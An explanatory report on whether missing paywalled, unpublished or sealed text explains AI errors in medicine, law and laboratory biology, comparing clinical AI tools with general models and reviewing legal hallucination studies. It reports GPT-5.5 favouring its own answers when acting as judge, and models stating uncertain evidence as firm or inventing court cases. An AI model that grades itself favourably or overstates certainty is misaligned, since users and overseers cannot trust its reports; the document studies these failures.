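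MedEvidence probably understates how much full text helps a capable model, because it excludes questions for which a reader most needs the full article. Polzak and colleagues kept only questions that someone could answer from the text they had, and they most often discarded a finding because the abstracts omitted the outcome or gave no clear statistics for it.

Models sometimes answered incorrectly even when they had the full article. One question asked whether daily testing of children who had been in contact with a Covid-19 case led to more infections than sending them home for ten days. The Cochrane reviewers called the effect uncertain because many staff test results were missing and the estimate was imprecise. All 24 models got the question wrong. DeepSeek V3 answered that there was no difference, and its explanation did not mention the missing results.

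DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every source study on its own supported the reviewers' conclusion, but only 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues conclude that models accepted studies' findings too readily. Prompting them to grade the quality of the evidence did not solve this, and lowered DeepSeek V3's accuracy by nearly 20%.

### Tests of later models

Later models are better at reading individual papers. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal*, published in August 2026, found that GPT-5 models matched experts at extracting and assessing evidence from cancer research. The models were still weak at criticising methods and noticing contradictions.

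Full text does not help every newer model either. In *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026), models chose which studies belonged in a review, first from abstracts and then from full articles. With full articles, DeepSeek-V3.2 selected more irrelevant studies and missed slightly more relevant ones than it had with abstracts, while GPT-OSS 120B missed fewer relevant ones. The two stages are different tasks, so the comparison is less direct than the one in MedEvidence.

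Combining studies remains harder for models than reading them. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) had models search for studies and write a conclusion, while software blocked access to the Cochrane review that already contained the answer. The researchers scored each conclusion from 0 to 1, based on how many of its facts the review supported and how many of the review's facts it included. The best system in the original test scored 0.337, and OpenAI's later GPT-6.1 Sol scored 0.411. The reviewers' own conclusions scored 0.95.

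To find out what went wrong, Jung and colleagues examined 20 records of the models' work. In 18, the model made mistakes when combining the evidence, such as presenting a very uncertain result as firm. Only six involved mistakes in finding or choosing sources. This suggests that paywalls were not the main problem, but it doesn't show how much a subscription would help, because the tool for searching papers covered only open-access articles.

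*EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) tested four freely downloadable models on questions from Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. The models could read only abstracts. They failed to give an adequate answer 2.3% of the time when they read the relevant review's abstract, and 29.8% of the time when they never retrieved the review. Some of that difference may arise because reviews on difficult questions are harder to find. The result still shows how useful second-hand coverage can be when its writers have read the full studies and judged their quality.

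Models still gave overconfident answers when the review was available. In 19–33% of runs, depending on the model, the answer's wording did not match the certainty of the evidence, and in 78% of those answers it was too strong. These figures are provisional because language models graded the answers and physicians had not finished reviewing the grading criteria, but they suggest that the tendency Yun and colleagues found has not disappeared.

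### Trials that nobody published

A subscription gives access only to published results. Companies and researchers sometimes finish a drug trial and never publish it, more often when the result is disappointing. Even a model trained on every journal article, including paywalled ones, would then be using evidence that makes the drug look better than it is.

This happened with reboxetine, an antidepressant that Pfizer sold under names including Edronax. European regulators approved it in 1997. IQWiG, the German institute that assesses medical treatments, later wanted to check how well the drug worked and found that many of the trial results were missing from the literature. According to the medical blog of PLOS, a scientific publisher, the institute's researchers asked Pfizer for the data repeatedly until they had what they needed.

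In 2010 researchers published an analysis that combined the published and unpublished trials of the antidepressant reboxetine. They found that 74% of the patient data had never appeared in print, according to Pharmafile's *Researchers unearth Pfizer’s buried data* (2010). The published trials had overstated reboxetine's benefit by up to 115% compared with a placebo and by up to 23% compared with other antidepressants, and had understated its harms. The researchers concluded that reboxetine was "an ineffective and potentially harmful antidepressant". Pfizer replied that it was "an effective treatment option", according to Fierce Pharma's *Buried data shows Pfizer psych drug 'ineffective'*.

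Before 2010, a model trained on the published trials would have learned the wrong conclusion from accurate copies of genuine articles. Better calibration, access to the full text and careful reading for spin would not have revealed the patients missing from those articles. A doctor with the best medical library in Germany would have had the same problem. The institute was able to correct the record because it could press the manufacturer for its files.

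A current model can learn the corrected conclusion because the analysis and the news coverage are online. For a drug whose missing trials nobody has pursued, the published articles may still be all that a model or a doctor has. There can be warning signs, as when the US regulator declined to give reboxetine final approval in 2001 because there was insufficient evidence that it worked. That decision was a reason to doubt the published trials, but without the unpublished data nobody could calculate how much they had exaggerated the benefit.

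## Clinical tools built on licensed sources

Developers can pay publishers for paywalled text, and several companies now offer doctors AI tools that answer from licensed or expert-written medical sources. If missing text causes many of the errors that general models make about medicine, these tools should make fewer of them. Two studies from June 2026 compared these tools with general models and got opposite results.

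### What the tools draw on

UpToDate is a medical reference work that doctors and hospitals subscribe to. More than 7,600 clinicians have contributed to its articles, which summarise the evidence on a medical problem and recommend what to do. Its chatbot, UpToDate Expert AI, draws only on these articles and links its statements to them, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Fast, trusted clinical AI answers*. It has no access to the wider web, as Fierce Healthcare's *Wolters Kluwer jumps into the AI market* notes. The chatbot therefore relies on second-hand accounts of research, but they are written by specialists who can read the full studies.

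OpenEvidence searches the research literature itself. The tool is free for verified US clinicians, and the company earns money from advertising. OpenEvidence (2025) announced a licence in February 2025 for everything that the publisher of the New England Journal of Medicine had put out in its main medical journals since 1990. A March 2026 deal with the publisher Wiley covers more than 400 journals and books, including Cochrane's reviews. A Wiley executive told Buntz (2026), in *What Wiley’s OpenEvidence deal shows*, that the tool finds relevant sources, summarises them, and shows the doctor a quotation or chart from each with a link to the original. A doctor without a subscription may still be unable to open the full article.

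This method seems to prevent invented references. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, examined all 4,979 references that OpenEvidence gave in response to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. They did not check whether the references supported the answers.

### The study that favoured general models

The first comparison came from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, a preprint by Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), used 1,000 questions from two public tests. Reviewers for the journal Nature Medicine pointed out that general models might have been trained on these questions. The team then added 100 questions that clinicians had put to NYU's internal version of GPT during their work, and tested newer models. Nature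 Medicine published the revised study on 12 June 2026.

The 500 questions from MedQA are multiple-choice and resemble those in the US medical licensing exam. The 500 from OpenAI's HealthBench call for written answers. The three general AI models taking the test also marked these answers, using criteria from doctors. For the 100 real questions, 12 clinicians rated the answers from 1 to 4 for correctness, completeness, safety and clarity, without knowing which system had written them. Three clinicians rated each answer. The scores are from Dennstädt's article *Medicine*, on the German technology site heise.

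| System | MedQA, % correct | HealthBench, out of 100 | Real questions, 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4 | 79.3 | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | 94.2 | 88.0 | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.2 | 77.0 | 3.52 |
| Google AI Overview | not tested | not tested | 3.27 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6 | 62.6 | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4 | 61.3 | 3.17 |

The general models scored higher on all three tests, although Claude led OpenEvidence by only three questions out of 500 on MedQA. All 12 clinicians ranked the general models above the clinical tools on the real questions. The clinicians often disagreed about individual answers, but usually by no more than one point.

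The overall ratings are a poor guide to accuracy because they combine it with other qualities. In their replies to reviewers (*Peer Review File*, 2026), Vishwanath and colleagues describe OpenEvidence's correctness as comparable and its weakness as communication. Its clarity score was 2.84. In optional notes on low-scoring answers, clinicians reported four factual errors by OpenEvidence, three each by GPT and Claude, and one by Gemini. They complained far more often that OpenEvidence's answers were incomplete (15 notes) or disorganised (13). No system produced significantly more hallucinations or harmful advice than the others.

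UpToDate's low score may instead reflect how often it declined to answer: 19% of the real questions, compared with 1–3% for the general models. If every refusal received the lowest mark, UpToDate's remaining answers averaged about 3.7, level with Gemini's. Refusing is the right response when the reference work does not cover a question, but it may earn little credit on a rating scale designed for answers.

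### The companies' objections

OpenEvidence called for a retraction, arguing first that the general models had probably learned the public test questions and answers in training. It also argued that HealthBench rewards style, citing a case where its tool lost 20% for leaving out a particular email header. Kucharski points out in *Benchmark bickering* that the company had itself publicised a perfect score on the US licensing exam a year earlier.

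Peter Bonis, chief medical officer of UpToDate's parent company, made a related criticism of HealthBench in *Clinical chatbots are taking medicine by storm. Should doctors trust them?* (Palmer, 2026), saying that AI judges "tend to reward family resemblance". UpToDate also criticised the sample as small and impossible to reproduce, because the team had released only some of the 100 real questions.

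The complaint about training does not apply to those 100 questions, which had never been public. OpenEvidence objected instead that the team had not explained how it chose them and that NYU was developing its own clinical model. The company also alleged that the researchers had asked for access to its software to build a competing product, and that the paper "coincidentally appeared" after the company refused. The journal had received the paper on 1 December 2025, according to Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*. Eric Oermann, the senior author, replied that the team stood by the study and had disclosed its interests as the journal required.

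Timing was another weakness, though it got less attention. The researchers collected the clinical tools' answers to the public tests between September and November 2025, but ran the general models in February 2026. They ran all the systems on the real questions in February, which is another reason those questions are the better evidence.

### The study that favoured OpenEvidence

Three days after the NYU paper appeared, OpenEvidence approached another group of researchers about a new comparison, which they released as a preprint less than two weeks later. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenEvidence with GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8, all of which could search the web. It used 620 questions that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in a single week of June. An AI model reworded each question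 slightly to protect privacy.

A total of 149 physicians made 1,156 comparisons in their own specialties. For each one, they saw two identically formatted answers without system names and judged on five measures which was better or whether they were about equal. The margin in the table is the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost, averaged over the other three systems. These results are for the two-thirds of physicians assigned to see answers without citations.

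| Measure | OpenEvidence | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +24.7 | −2.1 | −1.5 | −21.1 |
| Clinical utility | +29.6 | +3.5 | −13.7 | −19.4 |
| Source quality | +38.8 | −2.7 | −14.1 | −22.1 |
| Completeness | +30.9 | +3.1 | −3.8 | −30.2 |
| Ease of verification | +26.2 | +0.5 | −8.6 | −18.0 |

The 24.7-point margin on accuracy comes from physicians' comparisons of answers, so it does not mean that OpenEvidence was right 24.7% more often. Against GPT-5.5, for example, physicians rated OpenEvidence more accurate in 45.0% of comparisons, less accurate in 14.7%, and about equal in the rest. When Feng and colleagues counted only the cases where one answer was "much better", the margin on accuracy fell to 9.6 points.

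Feng and colleagues disclose that OpenEvidence helped plan the study's data collection, carried it out and paid the physicians. The questions came from the company's own users, who may bring it the kinds of questions it handles well. The paper has no separate funding statement. None of the researchers is affiliated with OpenEvidence, and Feng analysed the results without knowing which system was which, using methods the team had fixed in advance. The team has also published the questions, answers and ratings, so others can check them.

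The company emailed 12,000 physicians, and only 214 responded. About half of those who took part had OpenEvidence accounts. The tool led on accuracy by 33.8 points among account holders and 22.6 points among the others, so familiarity may have helped it but can't explain the whole lead.

The ratings also reflect physicians' impressions more than fact-checking. The median physician submitted all five judgements on a pair of answers in 127 seconds, which leaves little time to look anything up. OpenEvidence had its largest lead in the table on source quality, which these physicians judged without seeing the citations.

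### Why the results differ

Newer general models can't explain the reversal, because they should have been harder for OpenEvidence to beat. Gemini 3.1 Pro was also in both studies, and it finished ahead of OpenEvidence in one and behind it in the other.

The choice of questions probably explains only part of the difference between the two studies' results. The NYU study used questions its doctors had chosen to ask GPT, and the other study used questions doctors had chosen to ask OpenEvidence, so each may have favoured the system its questions were written for. Oermann told Palmer that the OpenEvidence questions were also much longer, but this is doubtful, since none of the 20 randomly chosen examples in Feng and colleagues' paper is longer than a sentence. Feng and colleagues also tested 187 questions from HealthBench, on which the NYU study had put OpenEvidence far behind, and physicians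 again preferred OpenEvidence on accuracy, by 14.1 points.

On HealthBench, AI models marked each answer against a list of criteria, whereas Feng and colleagues had specialists choose between two answers. Feng and colleagues also asked the three general models to judge the same pairs. GPT-5.5 favoured its own answers, especially on accuracy, which supports Bonis's criticism.

Physicians choosing between two answers tended to prefer the longer one, which biases this kind of comparison. GPT-5.5's answer was shorter in 83.4% of its comparisons. Its margin on accuracy was −23.2 points when its answer was shorter and +2.1 when it was longer. OpenEvidence won in both cases, by 17.2 points when its answer was shorter and 35.9 when it was longer.

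Different graders could also explain why doctors disagreed about the real questions. The 12 clinicians in the NYU study rated answers one at a time, and there is no indication that they were matched to questions in their specialty. A specialist is more likely to notice a subtle error, while a generalist may give more weight to clear writing.

Finally, OpenEvidence may have changed between the two studies. NYU's researchers typed questions into its website in February, before the Wiley deal, while Feng and colleagues used a direct software connection in June, after the deal. How questions are entered may also matter. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found in *First, do NOHARM* that clinical tools scored lower when people entered questions by hand than when software did, although they ran the two tests a few weeks apart.

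Wu and colleagues based their test on 100 cases in which Stanford doctors had asked a specialist for advice, so the questions came from neither OpenEvidence nor a chatbot. Specialists rated thousands of possible actions for benefit and harm, and an AI grader checked each system's advice against those ratings. Palmer reports that in July 2026 results, advice from four clinical tools, including OpenEvidence, could have caused severe harm in 2.9–5.4% of cases, compared with 8.9–24.6% for general models. Most of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend an important test.

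This is better evidence for the clinical tools than Feng and colleagues' study, because no vendor supplied the questions or paid the graders. But it does not show that the tools did better because of licensed text. When Wu and colleagues told both groups to give complete recommendations, the general models improved and the clinical tools got worse. Wu and colleagues think the tools' developers had already built in suitable instructions. Some of the tools' advantage could therefore come from instructions about what a consultation should include, rather than from better evidence.

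### The missing experiment

All three studies compared whole products. OpenEvidence differs from Gemini in its language model, search software, hidden instructions and layout, as well as its licences. A weak model with excellent sources could get the same score as a strong model with ordinary ones. In both June studies, the general models could also search the web and find free abstracts, open-access articles and summaries of paywalled work.

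Many of the questions probably did not need licensed text. One of Feng and colleagues' examples asks what size distinguishes a lung nodule from a lung mass, which a free textbook chapter can answer. Another asks what percentage of patients with a certain stage of rectal cancer took part in the OPRA trial. That figure might appear only in a table of the full article, and a physician who spent two minutes on the comparison would probably not notice if it was wrong.

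Some experiments come closer to isolating the effect of the sources. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* gave two models the correct abstract for each question, and their accuracy rose above 90%. When software had to find abstracts in PubMed, a free index of medical research, accuracy was 75–80%. Finding the right source therefore matters a great deal, but these abstracts were free, not licensed. In *Teaching large language models to reason like expert diagnosticians* (2025), OpenAI's o3 listed the correct source for 27% of clinical claims on its own, while a system that combined o3 with a database of medical papers did so for 54%. Like Al Kalbani and colleagues' test with a library login, this measured whether a system found articles, not whether its answers were right.

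A direct test would keep the model, instructions and search software the same and change only what the model could read:

| Condition | Text available to the model |
|---|---|
| No search | None beyond the question |
| Free text | Abstracts and open-access articles |
| Licensed text | The same, plus full paywalled articles |
| Correct passage | The passage that contains the answer |

The difference between the free and licensed conditions would show what the licence adds. If the model did much better with the correct passage than with the licensed collection, the search software would be failing to find text the developer had paid for.

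The researchers would need questions about articles published after the model's training ended, so the model could not answer from its weights. Some answers should be in a free abstract, and others only in the body of a paywalled article. A third group of questions should have no answer in any of the texts, to measure how often the model guesses. Specialists would write the correct answers from the full articles beforehand, and graders would count right answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

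Such a test need not be large, because the same model would answer every question in each condition. Suppose the licensed text corrected 8% of the answers and turned another 3% from right to wrong, perhaps by distracting the model with irrelevant passages. About 350 questions, a little over half the number Feng and colleagues used, would then give an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

The researchers would also have to find out how often doctors ask questions that need paywalled text. If a licence raised accuracy by 40 percentage points on those questions, but they made up only a tenth of what doctors ask, the overall gain would be 4 points.

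OpenEvidence could run this experiment by turning off its licensed sources for a sample of questions. Outsiders may be able to run a version too, because Wiley offers a connector that links its content to Claude. They could ask Claude the same questions with and without the connector, keeping web search on in both cases.

On 5 August 2026 OpenEvidence gained licensed access to journals from another large publisher, according to *Springer Nature and OpenEvidence announce agreement to maximise exposure of trusted findings* (2026). Asking the tool the same questions just before and after that date would have been a rough test of what the new text added, provided the company changed nothing else that week.

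## Court decisions and case files

It is easier in American law than in medicine to tell whether a model made a mistake because it lacked the relevant text. Anyone can read millions of judges' opinions online, but the parties' filings in the same cases are much harder to get, and some never become public.

### What courts keep and who can read it

The US Supreme Court decided 68 argued cases in each of its 2023 and 2024 terms, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026). The appeals courts one level below decided 24,318 cases on the merits in the year to 30 September 2025. U.S. Courts' *Table B-12*, which leaves out one specialised court, shows that 85.9% of these cases ended in an unpublished opinion or order.

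People can often read unpublished court decisions for free. Brown, Ford and colleagues (2022) explain in *Is Unpublished Unequal?* that these decisions set no precedent and usually give shorter reasons. The nonprofit Free Law Project collected about 3.4 million free orders and opinions from federal trial and bankruptcy courts (*We Have All Free PACER*, 2017). Its search site, CourtListener, now has more than 10 million opinions. The site also includes older case law that Harvard's law library digitised, and the group set out to scan another 2.5 million pages by autumn 2026 (Price (2026), *Free Law Project is Scanning America's Case Law*).

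An opinion is a small part of a case file, which also holds the complaint, motions, exhibits and transcripts. The federal courts keep these files online in PACER (Public Access to Court Electronic Records). It contains about two billion documents, according to Fix the Court (2026), a group that supports a Senate bill to make PACER free. A page costs 10 cents, rising to 12 in January 2027, but charges for most documents stop at 30 pages, and people who run up $40 or less in a quarter will pay nothing (U.S. Courts' *Judiciary Approves Funding for Case Management and Public Access Modernization* (2026)).

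PACER's terms suit someone following a single lawsuit. Buying everything would cost a developer far more. Reitman (2026), in *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away*, cites a 2016 estimate of about $1 billion. The total would be higher now, but the estimate was less than Anthropic's settlement over pirated books. Free Law Project offers free copies of tens of millions of PACER documents, fewer than one in twenty of the total.

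State courts handle far more disputes, about 20 million civil cases a year, according to *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (Lou and Shin, 2026). In *Our 2025 Director's Letter* (2025), Free Law Project planned to begin adding state court records only in 2026. Many older local files exist only on paper at the courthouse. A judge can also seal a file, closing it to the public. People who settle a lawsuit usually do so by private contract, and the public file may show only that they dropped the case.

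### What models knew about court decisions in 2024

In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues measured what language models know about case law. They sampled 5,000 decisions each from the Supreme Court, the appeals courts and the district courts, where federal trials take place, and put more than 800,000 questions about them to GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Google's PaLM 2 and Meta's Llama 2.

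The questions covered 14 tasks. Some asked for basic details, such as which court decided a case. Others asked for a quotation from the opinion, or for the holding, the legal point that the decision established. Dahl and colleagues could check answers for nine tasks against existing data. For the other five, they asked each question twice and had GPT-4 look for contradictions. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but this test misses mistakes that a model repeats, so the resulting error rates are minimums.

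On the checkable tasks, the models hallucinated between 58% (GPT-4) and 88% (Llama 2) of the time. Developers have long since replaced all four models, so these rates are out of date, but how the errors varied between courts and cases is still informative.

Dahl and colleagues report that errors were least common for the Supreme Court and most common for the district courts. Much of the difference comes from one question. The table gives GPT-4's hallucination rates, with three worked examples in the prompt, on the six tasks that covered all three court levels.

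| Question about a case | Supreme Court | Appeals courts | District courts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it exist? | 18.1% | 12.9% | 4.8% |
| Which court decided it? | 0.0% | 49.1% | 83.1% |
| What is its citation? | 68.9% | 46.8% | 27.0% |
| Who wrote the opinion? | 79.9% | 96.2% | 92.1% |
| Give a quotation from it | 85.4% | 63.7% | 74.3% |
| Name a case it cites | 82.8% | 95.8% | 92.8% |

Naming the court that decided a case is harder for lower-court cases because the citation in the prompt reveals the court's level, and there is only one Supreme Court but 13 appeals courts and 94 district courts. Averaged over all six questions, GPT-4's error rate rises from 56% on Supreme Court cases to 61% on appeals cases and 62% on district cases. Without the question about the court, it falls from 67% to 63% to 58%. Without that question, the other three models still do better on Supreme Court cases,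 but about equally well on appeals and district cases.

GPT-4 answered more reliably about Supreme Court decisions than about lower court decisions. When it was asked twice for a case's holding, its answers contradicted each other for 60% of Supreme Court cases, 83% of appeals cases and 77% of district cases, with 100 cases at each level. The study supports a difference between the Supreme Court and the courts below it, but not a steady decline in reliability from one level to the next.

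The comparison is complicated because declining to answer counted as not hallucinating. GPT-4 gave a false quotation from a district court case only 0.1% of the time when the prompt contained no examples, but 74.3% of the time when it contained three. GPT-3.5 went from 0% to 100%. If the models had known thousands of quotations, adding examples would not have made them give false ones, so they must have declined to answer until the examples indicated that an answer was expected. Dahl and colleagues found abstentions rare overall, but on this task whether the models abstained or guessed depended on whether the prompt included examples.

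Comparisons within one level of court avoid some of these problems. Among Supreme Court cases, error was lower for more prominent cases, with prominence measured by a case's place in the network of citations between cases. For every model except Llama 2, error fell sharply above the 90th percentile of prominence. The models did best on decisions made between 1953 and 1969 and worst on the oldest and newest.

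Among the appeals courts, the models did best on the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, and also did well on the Second, which includes New York. They tended to do badly on courts in the middle of the country, but did worst on the D.C. Circuit, which lawyers generally consider the most influential. A court's influence is therefore an unreliable guide to how well a model does on its decisions.

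### Rare decisions and missing ones

Dahl and colleagues sampled only decisions printed in the three standard series of federal case reports. They describe this text, which is in the public domain, as known training material for language models. Developers of commercial models don't publish full lists of their training text, so outsiders can't confirm this for every case. More recent evidence suggests that models have learned a good deal of the text in these reports. Demir (2026), in *Commit or Abstain?*, gave models only a case's citation and five possible holdings. The strongest picked the right holding about three times in four, compared with one time in five for random guessing.

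Rarity probably explains why models knew obscure decisions less well than famous ones, since absence from the web can't. Thousands of later opinions, textbooks and news articles repeat what the Supreme Court held in a famous case, while a district court's ruling may appear on a few websites and be discussed nowhere else. In the extreme case, the ruling is a singleton, a fact that appears only once in the training data, and Kalai and Vempala expect a calibrated model to make errors on such facts.

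The opinions were already public, so buying every document in PACER would have done little to correct these mistakes. A search tool that opened the opinions would have helped much more. Because the study tested models on public opinions, it gives no estimate of how often they are wrong about filings they could never have read.

Researchers could test whether sharing a court filing online affects how accurately a model answers questions about it. Free Law Project's archive includes PACER documents that users bought and then shared. They could compare a model's answers about these filings with its answers about similar ones from the same court that nobody has shared. They would have to match the cases for publicity, because people are more likely to buy documents from lawsuits in the news.

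### Legal accuracy in 2026

Later models invent fewer cases, but the improvement has not been steady. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) gave the same 92 requests for legal documents to eight generations of ChatGPT's default free model. They checked more than 8,000 resulting citations and counted a citation as a hallucination if no such case existed or the name belonged to a different case. The hallucination rate was around 25% for early GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for GPT-4o in mid-2024 and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025.

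Newer models' use of less famous cases may contribute to the increase, but it doesn't alone explain why GPT-5.1 did worse. GPT-3.5 mostly cited landmark cases, with a median of more than 500 later citations. The lowest median, 105, belonged to a version of GPT-4o, the family with the fewest inventions.

Demir tested whether language models abstain when the right authority is missing. Each of the 5,314 questions gave a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case removed, and asked which of several holdings belonged there. In 1,670 questions, Demir replaced the right holding with a similar one from another case, so the correct answer was "none of the listed holdings". Six general language models picked a holding anyway in many of those questions, from 38% for Gemini 3.8 Flash to 86% for GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model. Claude Haiku 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, picked one in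 81%.

Most of these models were inexpensive, and Demir ran them with little or no reasoning, so a leading model allowed to reason for longer might do better. The result still illustrates the tendency to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 88.2% on the original questions, where a right answer was always available.

Demir also tested "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, Jev, picked a wrong holding in 30% of the questions that had no correct option, but it also abstained on 26% of those that had one. Using two models together worked better. When Demir accepted Gemini's answer only if a decision model called pplx-decider agreed, wrong citations fell from 18.4% to 9.4% of all questions, but the share of questions sent to a person unnecessarily rose from 3.0% to 12.7%.

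Giving a language model the text of the law doesn't eliminate errors. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) analysed eight systems that retrieve passages from the EU's data protection regulation or Luxembourg's civil code, both of which are public. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one unsupported claim, depending on the system and the law. These figures need some caution because, for one system on the civil code, answers that contradicted the law outright were twice as common as answers with any unsupported claim, even though the paper's definitions imply that every contradictory answer contains an unsupported claim. The models were also old by late 2026, the newest being GPT-5.

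Commercial research tools have the advantage of licensed databases. Demir cites a 2025 evaluation by Magesh and colleagues in which such tools hallucinated on 17–33% of queries, though some were marketed as free of hallucinations. There appears to be no comparable test of the tools lawyers use in late 2026.

### Why courts catch invented cases

Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer, keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, of legal decisions that deal with hallucinated material. It had 1,455 entries on 17 May 2026 and, according to Demir, 2,203 on 19 October, 1,264 of them from 2026. With some exceptions, the database includes a case only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material; an allegation by the other side is not enough. The total therefore counts the errors that courts noticed and is a poor guide to how many they missed.

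*Bridging Legal Interpretation and Formal Logic* (2026) cites an April 2026 Reuters report that Sullivan & Cromwell, a large law firm, had apologised for AI hallucinations in a court filing. Using a licensed tool does not guarantee accuracy either. On 2 October 2026 a federal court in New York issued an order in *Mercante v. Tarzia* about filings that relied on an AI tool on Westlaw, a subscription database. Demir recounts that the author of the filings admitted taking legal propositions from the tool without confirming them.

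Lawsuits are unusual in that the other side gains by finding invented cases, which helps to expose them. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 case that made the problem famous, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. The airline's lawyers challenged the citations, and the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. According to Charlotin's entry, the lawyers had used ChatGPT because their research subscription gave them limited access to federal decisions.

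Checking a case citation can also produce a definite answer, because the citation gives a volume and page in a series of reports, and only one case starts there. Liu and colleagues give the example of "In re Grand Jury Subpoenas, 995 F.2d 348", but the case on page 348 of that volume is *Malcolm v. National Gypsum Co.* Archivists who can't find a letter have no equivalent way to check whether it exists.

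The check is less conclusive for people without a subscription. Liu and colleagues' test material included 132 correct citations that a CourtListener lookup did not find. Used as citation checkers, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as false and GPT-5 flagged 25%. GPT-5 also caught only 53% of wrong page references, partly because page numbers for many cases are available only in commercial databases. Canada has a free national database with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, and one tribunal there described checking a case as "a simple search".

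A person has to read an opinion, not just look up its citation, to tell whether it supports the argument. In 933 of Charlotin's 2,203 matters, somebody cited a real authority for something it does not support. The checking falls to opponents and judges, and AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026) quotes a New York judge's warning that such mistakes waste the time and money of both. Some opponents can't do this checking. About three-quarters of state civil cases involve at least one person without a lawyer, according to Lou and Shin, who argue that such people are the least able to detect a model's errors.

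### False claims about closed files

Suppose a chatbot says that a hospital paid a family $2 million in 1994 to settle a negligence suit. If the county court has the file only on paper, someone has to go to the courthouse to check the claim. The file may confirm that the family sued and later dropped the case, but it probably won't give the amount. The hospital, the family, their lawyers and perhaps an insurer know the amount, but they may have agreed not to disclose it. The hospital could deny the figure, but it might have to break that agreement to prove the figure wrong.

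If a judge has sealed the file, the public can't read it even at the courthouse. Someone with no part in the case can ask the court to unseal it, but wanting to check a chatbot's answer is unlikely to be a good enough reason. A search tool might find a second-hand account in a newspaper article from the time, but that wouldn't be enough to settle a question about what the sealed documents contain.

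When a chatbot answers a neighbour's or recruiter's question about someone, no opposing lawyer checks the answer for mistakes, as one would with a legal brief, and the person it concerns may never see it. Charlotin's database would include such an error only if somebody repeated it in a legal proceeding and the court noticed.

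## Laboratory skill that written instructions do not carry

Instructions for routine laboratory work are easy to find online, so language models have had many chances to learn them. But someone who has never worked in a laboratory may follow them and still fail. Part of what a technician knows is tacit knowledge of the kinds Polanyi and Collins described. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that people acquire it from mentors at the bench, not by reading.

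Biosecurity researchers have studied this gap closely to find out whether a model could help an untrained person make a dangerous virus. They have had novices work with low-risk materials in real laboratories and compared those who could use a model with those who could not.

### A trial with 153 novices

The largest of these studies is *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), which ran for eight weeks in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the latest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The models' biological safety filters were off, so they can't explain the results.

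Each participant could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions. The five tasks were handling very small volumes of liquid, keeping human cells alive, assembling pieces of DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. The researchers stated the goal of each task but gave no method. Participants had to find a method, choose materials from a list that included irrelevant items, and work without help from other people. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

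The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which involved cells, DNA and the virus. Four people with models did so (5.2%), as did five without (6.6%). If the models made no difference, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable to them about 76% of the time (P = 0.759).

*Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, gives the success rates for individual tasks.

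| Task | Internet and models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Handling small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

The difference on the cell task came closest to statistical significance, with a P value of 0.059. The group with models also succeeded at it about six days sooner and in fewer attempts. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with models succeeded, compared with 62.5% of those without, a significant difference (P = 0.025). But excluding people who dropped out weakens the protection against bias that random assignment gives, and Hong and colleagues ran many comparisons, so one significant result is only suggestive.

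Models also seemed to help people get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the last step of the DNA task. (Active Site's summary reports 16 of 17 steps.) These results are weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who completes the fifth step of a task has usually completed the first four, so an early lead carries through the later counts. A statistical analysis of how far each person got put the probability that models helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

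### How large an effect the trial could have missed

Hong and colleagues had planned for many more successes. When they chose the size of the trial, they assumed that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models would complete the core tasks. In a survey covered by the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, biologists and experienced forecasters expected 12% and 27%. They overestimated both groups, so they misjudged how hard the tasks were as well as how much models would help.

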